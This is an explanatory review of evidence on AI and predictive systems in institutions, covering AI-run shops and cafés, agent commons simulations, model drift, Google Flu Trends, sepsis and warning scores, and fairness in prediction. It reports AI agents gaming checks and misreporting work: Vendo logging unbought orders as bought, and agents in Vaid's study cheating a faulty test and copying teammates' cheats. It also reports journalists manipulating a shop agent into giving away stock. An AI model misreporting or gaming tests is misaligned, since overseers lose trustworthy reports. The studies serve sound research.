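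Anthropic changed many things at once, so it is unclear from the results how much each change helped. Its employees had also grown tired of pressing the shopkeeper for deals. Wall Street Journal journalists, who had not, talked the system into giving away its entire stock when they tested it in December 2025, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The newsroom's agents also ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Anthropic had invited the journalists to look for weaknesses, so this was a harsher test than an ordinary expansion. Still, it shows that good results with one group of customers may not carry over to another.

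The office business later did well, according to its operator. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Petersson as doubting that people could do much better. If that is right, Project Vend went against the general rule by failing at first and working later.

### Shops, a café and fifteen new businesses

Andon Labs next gave Luna, an agent built on Claude, a shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000 and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna managed two human employees. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that soon after the shop opened in April 2026, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. A Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював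 магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, put the early loss at about $13,000. Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day in sales to break even.

In August, Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had lost track of the policy it had written and needed a reminder before the dismissal. A reporter who visited in September found no customers and a business losing money fast.

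Andon Labs' café in Stockholm passed a labour inspection but has sold little. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days in November. On many days, the cost of running the model alone matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

Neither business appears to have had a profitable period, so commercially both look like immediate failures. But the agents kept operating for months, which many of the 2025 models could not do even in a simulation. Many new shops run by people also lose money, and without a similar human-run shop for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the loss the agents caused.

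In the newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the strongest public models each started five real online businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 businesses lost money in the 77 hours after their launch on 30 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost an average of $203 per business, and Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost an average of $256. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89, although it sold nothing. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), it spent only $65 per business on advertising. Three days is too short to judge a new business, and ranking by profit over that period favours a model that does very little.

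An agent's records can also look better than its work. About 25 Fortune journalists asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. While handling dozens of simultaneous requests, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it had not bought them. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the supplies arrived just in time. Until that night, a manager who relied on Vendo's notes would have had no reason to step in.

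### Five agents and a shared resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, which tests whether agents can govern a resource they all depend on. Five copies of the same language model share a resource such as a lake of fish. They talk to one another and decide each month how much to catch.

Suppose the lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double in number, up to 100 tonnes. Five agents who each take 10 tonnes a month can continue indefinitely. If they each take 12, the lake holds 80 tonnes the next month and 40 the month after, too little for a third catch of 60. For the first two months, the greedier group catches 20% more than the cautious one, so an observer who counted only the catch would rate it as better managed.

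In the original experiments, only the most capable models ever sustained the resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of simulations. Success depended heavily on communication between the agents. Some groups that had learned to cooperate later collapsed when the researchers added a greedy newcomer.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated key experiments. Large models could cooperate whether or not the prompt told them how much they could all take before the resource shrank, but smaller models failed without that information. The 54% figure describes models from 2024, so it is a poor guide to current ones. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examines agents that can change their own institutions during a collapse.

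### Cheating that spreads among agents

An institution that runs on many agents has a further weakness because the agents read and build on one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests used to check the code was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass that test and required agents to report a task they could not complete. The figures below come from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which is unrelated to the shop manager of the same name.

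| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, where others could copy it. Cheating could also carry over to new work. Seventy percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record.

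Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheat in each network. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Because honest code failed the faulty test, a manager who watched the pass rate would have seen it improve as cheating spread.

Warnings from honest agents kept the figure at 12%, but they were less effective once a cheat had been accepted. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about a cheat that was not marked as accepted in the record. When the cheat had already been marked as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

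Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the study shows how cheating can spread but not how often it would start in a benefits office, for example.

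### How far this applies to public institutions

Some of these faults could easily occur in a public office. An agent that handles benefit claims might misread a date, record work it has not done or give in to persistent claimants, and a second agent built on the same model might approve its mistakes. The remedies that helped in Project Vend, such as fixed procedures and better records, are also commonly used in public administration.

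The main difference between running a shop and running a benefits office is how quickly failure becomes visible. When a shop sells below cost, its bank balance soon falls, and dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. A benefits office that wrongly refuses claims may report higher savings, and the people it refuses cannot go to another office. A model's success at running a shop, even steadily for a year, is therefore weak evidence that it would run a benefits office well.

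The trials are also short by the standards of government. Kentucky's judges drifted back to their old habits over several years, while the longest simulation here covers one year and the San Francisco shop opened only in April 2026. The vending machine simulation leaves out new laws, staff changes and replacement of the model itself, all of which a public agency would have to cope with.

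## Follow-up studies: whether accuracy lasts after deployment

The longest simulated business ran for one year, but a hospital or a benefits office may use the same model for much longer, which leaves more time for drift.

### Three kinds of drift

A model can lose accuracy because the population changes. Suppose a hospital's model is right about 95% of patients who come for planned surgery and 80% of emergency patients. If emergency patients rise from 20% to 80% of the total, overall accuracy falls from 92% to 83%, although the model is as accurate as before for each type of patient.

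The relation between signs and outcome can also change. If a new virus makes a mild fever a sign of serious illness, a model trained before the virus appeared will underestimate how ill feverish patients are. The way data is recorded can change too, as when a laboratory starts reporting results in different units or a hospital uses a new billing code for the same illness.

| What changes | What monitoring would show |
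|---|---|
| The population | The mix of cases and the number of alerts shift, but accuracy for each type of case stays about the same |
| The relation between signs and outcome | Incoming data may look normal, but outcomes at each score change, which only ground truth can reveal |
| The recording of data | One field or one site jumps on a particular date, while other measures of the same thing stay steady |

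Several of these can happen at once. A system's own predictions can also change the data, as the bank's did in the earlier example.

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that can make organs fail. When Covid-19 arrived, its daily alerts across 24 American hospitals rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. That is about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. Nurses at the university's hospital found the volume unmanageable, and the hospital paused the alerts.

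The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which points to a change in population. But the number of alerts doesn't show how many of the extra alerts were correct. The researchers would have needed to check which patients developed sepsis to learn whether the relation between signs and sepsis had also changed.

### How models age when nobody retrains them

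In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested how AI models age, using 32 datasets. Fifteen covered flight delays at American airports, eleven share prices, four waiting times at hospital clinics, and two the weather in Basel. They tried four standard types of model on each dataset, giving 128 pairs of model and dataset. The types were linear regression, a neural network, and two methods that combine many decision trees (random forest and gradient boosting).

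In each of thousands of simulated deployments, the researchers picked a random start date, trained the model on the preceding year of data and tested it on data from a later date. They then divided its average squared error at the later date by its error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 means that the error had doubled.

The often-quoted result is that, in 91% of the pairs, the model became less accurate when left alone. This is not a failure rate for AI systems in use. The paper sets no minimum increase in error that counts as degradation, so the figure may include small increases. Flights and share prices make up 26 of the 32 datasets, and none of the models made decisions about people.

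The study included only models that were fairly accurate to begin with, so it can't show whether a model with excellent early results is more likely to decline than one with middling results. Testing the general rule requires that comparison.

The individual patterns are more informative than the 91% figure. Some models kept nearly the same error for years. On one weather dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then broke down, while a linear regression stayed accurate throughout. Others stayed accurate on average, but their errors became more erratic. Some errors rose and fell with the seasons, so a check after six months might find a loss of accuracy that would be gone by the end of the year.

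Vela and colleagues argue that ageing is separate from drift because some models aged badly even on data chosen for its lack of abrupt changes. But a fixed model in an unchanging world would have the same average error at any age, so something in the data must have changed, even if the change was too subtle to see on a chart. Their results are better evidence that some models withstand gradual change better than others. A random forest, for example, can't predict a value higher than any in its training data, so it will eventually underestimate a share price that keeps rising.

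A more recent hospital study, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), detected no drift in the weekly accuracy of the second version of Epic's sepsis model. The researchers trained the model on patients from January to May 2023 and tested it from March to August 2024, when its newest training data were 9 to 15 months old. Staff could not see the scores, so the model could not influence their decisions. The test also lasted less than six months, so it could have missed a slower decline.

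### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate how much flu was circulating from people's searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already measured the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but its figures arrived one to two weeks late, while Google's took about a day. To build the model, Google compared the 50 million most common searches with the CDC's records for 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best.

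*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google Flu Trends' estimates with official figures over ten flu seasons. The model's national R² (the share of variation it accounted for) was 0.91 in the years used to build it and 0.64 from then until August 2009. The first figure will be inflated, because Google picked the model's 45 searches out of 50 million and some will have matched the early data by chance. But the model did about as well on a season of data that Google had held back as a test as it had on the data used to build it.

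| Flu wave | Official share of visits at the peak | Google's estimate at its peak |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Autumn 2009, after Google rebuilt the model | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Winter 2012–13 | 6.1% | 10.6% |

During the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the original Google Flu Trends model registered only about 3% of the doctor visits above the normal seasonal level. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), by a team from Google and the CDC, offers several explanations. Nearly half the search volume in the model concerned complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and people searched for these less than the number of flu cases would have suggested. The pandemic also began in spring, when people may describe their symptoms differently. And more people with mild illness seem to have gone to the doctor in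 the first weeks, which would have raised the official figure even if the amount of flu had not changed.

Google rebuilt its flu model in September 2009 with about 160 search terms and data from the first wave, and the new model followed the autumn wave closely. But from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, according to *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), as quoted in BuzzFeed News' *What If Google Can't Predict Flu Outbreaks?* In the winter of 2012–13, the estimated peak was 74% too high and three weeks late.

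Google's R² for that winter was still 0.90. R² here measures how closely the two series rise and fall together, so it can be high even when one is far above the other. Anyone monitoring only R² would have thought the system was working well.

Olson and colleagues suggest that people's search habits had changed, and that later epidemics differed from earlier ones in timing, location and the ages of the people who fell ill. Changes to the searches Google suggests to users could also have contributed, because they would alter the counts without any change in illness.

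Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that critics judged the system too harshly. The CDC revises its first figures for each week as late reports come in, so those figures contain errors too. Outside 2012–13, Google's average squared error was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figures, which came out nearly a week after Google's. In 2012–13 it was 33 times as large. Google closed the service in 2015 without giving a reason.

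### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. It released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk and 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 for the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

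Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group a warning could have helped most.

The gap between the two AUC figures came largely from the definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such a test by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. In a later Michigan study reported by HealthITAnalytics, the model was 87% accurate over the whole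 hospital stay, 62% before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 53% before anyone ordered a blood culture.

The model was therefore weak from the start, but a flawed measure concealed this, so the low AUC is not evidence of decay. Epic replied that the Michigan researchers had set a low alert threshold, which would produce more false positives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A low threshold could explain some of the alert burden but not the low AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

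In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions across 227,091 hospital visits.

| | AUC reported by Epic | AUC at four health systems |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65–0.84 |
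| Version 2 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 |

The new version did better at every site, and this time the developer's figures were close to what outsiders found. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

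The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores at that point. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If the model catches 60% of the remaining cases, it catches about 42% of the total.

The result also depends on who counts as having sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version against three standard definitions and found AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. If a hospital switched definitions, its measured accuracy could rise or fall even if the model and patients stayed the same. Results also depend on whether a study judges the model once per patient or judges every score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many studies judge once per patient. At the four health systems,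 the second version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 when judged once per hospital visit, but 0.75 to 0.85 when every score was judged by whether sepsis began within 12 hours.

Epic's model improved after a poor start, but in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second. The 2026 comparison began as soon as each site switched on the new version, so it can't show whether the gain will last.

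### Six hospital warning scores at Yale

A model can keep its accuracy for years and still be worse than a simpler alternative. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores that warn of a patient's decline, using 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven Health System between 2019 and 2023. A warning counted as correct if the patient was transferred to intensive care or died on the ward within 24 hours. The table shows four of the six scores, with alert thresholds set so that each score caught about half of the declines.

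| Score | Type | AUC | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Machine learning | 0.895 | 17.3% |
| NEWS | Simple points system | 0.829 | 9.5% |
| Rothman Index | Commercial AI | 0.828 | 6.9% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Commercial AI | 0.808 | 6.3% |

Staff can calculate NEWS by hand, but its alerts were right more often than those of two commercial AI products. A hospital that compared Epic's index only with having no score would not have found this.

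The research team included people from AgileMD, the company behind eCART, which ranked first. The team calculated eCART and NEWS scores afterwards from records, whereas the two commercial AI scores were running while patients were being treated. Staff could therefore have acted on a correct alert from a commercial score and prevented the decline it predicted, making the alert look wrong. Epic's index also appeared to beat NEWS in two of three earlier studies elsewhere, though those studies defined decline differently.

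### Hurricane forecasts

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in late June 2025, after the Center had tested them with outside partners (WLRN, *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting*, 2026). James Franklin, a former branch chief there, checked forecasts from the full 2025 season and found that Google DeepMind's model had predicted both the paths and the strength of Atlantic storms better than any other model, although its results varied from storm to storm (Freedman, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, 2025).

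The model's lead lasted into a second season. Up to 6 September 2026, its five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the Center's official ones, the meteorologist Michael Lowry writes in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In October it correctly forecast that Hurricane Isaias would make landfall in the Florida Panhandle, while conventional models forecast Louisiana, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). Google DeepMind (2026) calculates that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

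DeepMind's model has a smaller advantage in forecasting a storm's strength. In 2026 it only kept pace with the official forecast, and an older method that combines several models did better than both. Its forecasts can also change sharply from one run to the next, while officials deciding whether to evacuate an area need stable ones. Its track forecasts for Hurricane Lowell had the lowest average error, but Franklin thought the Center's forecasters had settled on the right track sooner.

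Not every AI model has been as successful. In 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' model predicted storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than a simple estimate from past averages. In August 2026, its developers introduced a correction that cut the error in strength forecasts by two-thirds in tests on the 2025 storms.

### Breast screening

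Sweden's randomised trial of AI in breast screening covered about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it. False alarms were no more common with AI. Earlier results showed that the AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

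To calculate those percentages, the researchers also had to count the cancers that screening missed. Most of these are found only when a woman is diagnosed before her next screening appointment, so the trial needed about two years of follow-up. Such cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial shows that the AI worked well in real clinics over that period, but it did not test whether the software would remain accurate after a change such as a clinic buying new scanners.

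### Whether fast, independent ground truth explains the difference

One possible explanation for lasting accuracy is that some systems quickly receive data on actual outcomes, from a source they can't influence. Hurricane track forecasting fits this explanation well, because forecasters learn within days where a storm went, and no forecast can move it. A storm's strength is harder to observe because direct measurements are sparse over the open ocean, as Kieu (2026) explains in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*. The AI model's smaller advantage in predicting strength also fits the explanation, although Kieu mainly argues that models lack detailed data to learn from.

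Researchers can check a sepsis prediction within days, but the alert may affect the result. The usual research definition of sepsis requires staff to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders, making the prediction look correct. Recorded sepsis rates at the four health systems stayed the same after the new version was introduced, so this effect was probably small there.

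Google Flu Trends is the clearest example of a system that was inaccurate despite frequent feedback. Its estimates ran too high for most of two years, even though the CDC published independent figures every week. Zillow's house-buying business also failed, although it learned the true price of each house when it resold it. By contrast, the AI used in breast screening did well even though missed cancers took years to come to light.

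How an institution uses ground truth seems to matter more than how fast it arrives. The Hurricane Center compares its models over whole seasons, and its forecasters blend the best of them for each storm. Google revised its American flu model in 2009, August 2013 and August 2014, the first two times after a conspicuous failure. Lazer and colleagues argued that regularly recalibrating the model against the CDC's figures would have largely prevented the errors.

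Kandula and Shaman tested a correction of this kind on past seasons. For each week, they used only the data available at the time and adjusted Google's newest estimate using the previous three weeks of its estimates and the CDC's figures. The adjustment cut squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, and the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's own first figures.

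## Follow-up studies: whether accurate predictions improve outcomes

A correct prediction helps only if someone acts on it and the action works. A rain forecast is enough to decide whether to take an umbrella, because umbrellas work for everyone and carrying one doesn't change the weather. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this example to argue that many policy decisions need only a good prediction. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) reply in *Against Predictive Optimization* that they came across no real policy problem as simple as the umbrella example.

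### Risk compared with benefit from help

A warning that a student will drop out is useless if the college can't offer anything that would help. Warnings may also lead staff to help students who wouldn't benefit, or provide information that staff could have gotten more easily.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, imagines two students at risk of dropping out. One is struggling with coursework, and the other plans to leave to found a start-up. Academic support would help the first student far more. The invented figures below illustrate how much this difference can matter.

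| 100 students who | Drop out without help | Drop out with help | Dropouts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| plan to leave for a job | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| are failing courses | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| are doing well | 5 | 4 | 1 |

If the college can help 100 students and chooses them using a model that estimates every dropout risk exactly, it will help those who plan to leave and prevent two dropouts. Helping the students who are failing courses instead would prevent 15.

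The benefit of help to a student is their risk of dropping out without it minus their risk with it. Nobody can observe both for the same student, so dropout records don't contain the difference. Estimating the benefit usually requires a trial that offers help to students at random, or a close substitute.

Kleinberg and colleagues' main example was hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. Patients who die within months of surgery gain little from it, so the team proposed giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to other patients. By their estimate, this would avert 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived, about 79% of those passed over. Wang and colleagues add that surviving doesn't always mean benefiting, since some survivors have severe complications.

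Software that estimates how much a programme will help someone can still fail if staff ignore it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot in which software suggested the employment programme likely to help each jobseeker most. Randomly selected caseworkers had access to these suggestions but largely disregarded them.

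### Wisconsin's school dropout warnings

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, family income and school size, to estimate how likely the pupil was to graduate from high school on time. Counsellors mainly used the results to decide which pupils to look at first when a new group entered ninth grade, at about age 14.

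In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues followed about 215,000 pupils who had received risk scores in eighth grade. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk. The AUC was 0.80, below the 0.86 reported in an early paper on the system.

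The scores were too low, but they ranked pupils in roughly the right order, though less reliably between white and non-white pupils. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, white pupils had scores of about 0.35 and non-white pupils about 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have helped white pupils before non-white pupils at equal risk.

The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff, to test whether the warnings helped. Pupils with an estimated chance of graduating just below 75.5% generally received a high-risk label, and those just above it a moderate-risk label. The two groups were otherwise almost identical, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would probably be due to the label and how schools responded to it. A second comparison used the cutoff between moderate and low risk,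 at about 81.5%.

| Change of label | Pupils compared | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |

A gain of 5 points would be substantial, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no gain. The comparison covered only districts that logged in at least once a year, so lack of use doesn't easily explain the lack of a clear gain. Still, a single login doesn't show that staff acted on the scores. The design measures effects only near the cutoffs, so it can't show whether a warning helped pupils at much higher risk.

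The researchers then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on facts about a pupil's school and district. Among the 11% of pupils each model ranked most at risk, 61% graduated on time in the full model's group and 68% in the other. Because the two groups are the same size, help that raised every pupil's chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points would produce as many extra graduates in either one.

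That conclusion assumes that help works equally well for everyone who isn't already very likely to graduate. If help instead worked for one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise fail to graduate on time, targeting it with the individual model would produce about 49 extra graduates per 1,000 pupils helped, compared with 40 for the school-level model. Perdomo and colleagues don't test which assumption is closer to the truth, but they suggest that the school-level group might respond better to help because its members had higher test scores and attendance.

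School-level information worked so well partly because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income and race. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that school-level predictions are also easier to act on, since a state can direct money or training to a whole school. But they miss struggling pupils in successful schools. The researchers also warn against applying their result to very different places, such as New York City.

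Randomised trials of similar systems have found modest effects. Perdomo and colleagues describe one with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, in which chronic absence fell slightly after a year but suspensions and low grades did not. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system in that trial also reduced course failure. The result was much clearer in a trial at Georgia State University, where Liu and colleagues report that over six years, an advising programme guided by student data raised graduation by 7 percentage points. The programme combined data with advice, so the gain doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

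### Predicting cost in place of need

In Wisconsin, the model predicted the outcome that schools wanted to change. Many American health systems instead used predicted cost to choose patients for programmes that provide extra nursing and medical appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) examined one widely used commercial algorithm, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified for its programme patients above the 97th percentile of risk, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

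The algorithm didn't use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 a year and care for white patients cost $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less because they received less of it. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

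To measure the disparity, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used information about patients' later health, so a real algorithm could not be expected to match this result.

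In a more realistic test, the researchers trained new models in the same way but changed the label, the outcome that a model learns to predict. They then compared the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs from the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Someone judging the models by how well they predicted cost would have chosen the first. That was a normal way to judge them, since the Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind on cost prediction.

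Doctors corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted illnesses at each score.

This is a case of hidden harm, because the algorithm looked good on the chosen measure while passing over sicker patients. The study doesn't show how much those patients' health suffered, or test the hospitals' assumption that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from the programme.

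On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group to stop using the algorithm, Impact Pro, unless the company could show it was not discriminatory, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that Obermeyer's team was already working with the developer on the problem.

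### The paradox of prioritization

A better label changes who receives help but doesn't create more of it. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) examines how the gaps between groups change when there is less help to give out. It compares strict ranking, which serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, with weighting, which reserves a share of places for each category.

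Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 people who need housing. 60 people from A and 40 from B are high priority, and everyone else is low priority. The weighted system reserves 70% of places for high-priority people, and everyone within a category has the same chance of a place.

| System and number of places | A housed | B housed | Gap in points | A's relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
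| Strict ranking, 150 places | 80% | 70% | 10 | 14% |
| Strict ranking, 20 places | 12% | 8% | 4 | 50% |
| Weighting, 20 places | 10.8% | 9.2% | 1.6 | 17% |

When places fall from 150 to 20 under strict ranking, the percentage-point gap between A's and B's chances shrinks, but A's relative advantage grows. An official who tracks only the percentage-point gap could conclude that the system had become fairer, even though B's chances had fallen relative to A's.

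Moon and Guha calculate the same effect with October 2024 shelter data from a large North American city, assuming that families have priority over single adults. If only 5% of people in shelters received housing, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others would get it, a gap of about 1 percentage point that makes refugees' chances 26% higher. Giving families a weight of 70% and single adults 30% would reduce that advantage to 13%.

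The calculation shows why an efficient ranking is a poor substitute for more housing, because 95% of people would go without under either system. It doesn't establish that weighting is better. Weighting gives some places to people whom the policy considers less vulnerable, and Moon and Guha chose the weights arbitrarily. They also didn't measure how people in the shelters perceived the gap.

### Seven objections to predictive optimization

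Wang and colleagues argue that problems like these recur across systems that use predictive optimization. They define this as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. A fixed rule for benefits doesn't qualify, because it isn't learned from data. PredPol doesn't qualify either, because it selects places rather than people, and a system that chose whole schools for help would be excluded for the same reason.

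They raise seven objections:

1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Courts can reduce missed hearings by sending defendants reminders, without predicting who will miss one.
2. The measurable target may differ from what matters, as when arrests stand in for crimes.
3. The training data may not match the place of use. Some courts use the Public Safety Assessment where the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in its training data, so its thresholds lead to too much detention.
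4. Social outcomes are hard to predict. A simple model with two facts about a defendant was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool with access to 137.
5. Differences in performance between groups may have no technical remedy.
6. People need explanations and appeals, which use up much of the money that automation was meant to save.
7. People adapt to the measure. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that a hungry person has a right to steal, and they can easily guess which answer is safer.

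The fifth objection has a mathematical basis. Suppose a calibrated score gives every defendant a 60% or 20% risk of reoffending, and a court flags everyone at 60%. In a group of 100 with 50 people at each level, the court wrongly flags 20 of the 60 who would not reoffend, or 33%. In another group of 100, with 25 people at 60% and 75 at 20%, it wrongly flags 10 of 70, or 14%. The score is calibrated in both groups, but the false positive rates differ because the groups have different base rates of reoffending, 40% and 30%.

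To find examples, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, including news stories, machine-learning papers and descriptions of modelling contests. They found 47 possible cases and chose eight based on how important the decision was and how widely institutions used the system. All eight were still in use and had enough documentation to study. The table uses the summary on their project page.

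| System | What the institution cares about | What the software predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years or a missed court date |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care or repeated referrals within two years |
| HireVue | Job performance | Success after joining a firm |
| EAB Navigate | Student dropout | Varies, for example enrolment the next autumn |
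| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone was assessed as high risk |
| Impact Pro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs |
| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy |

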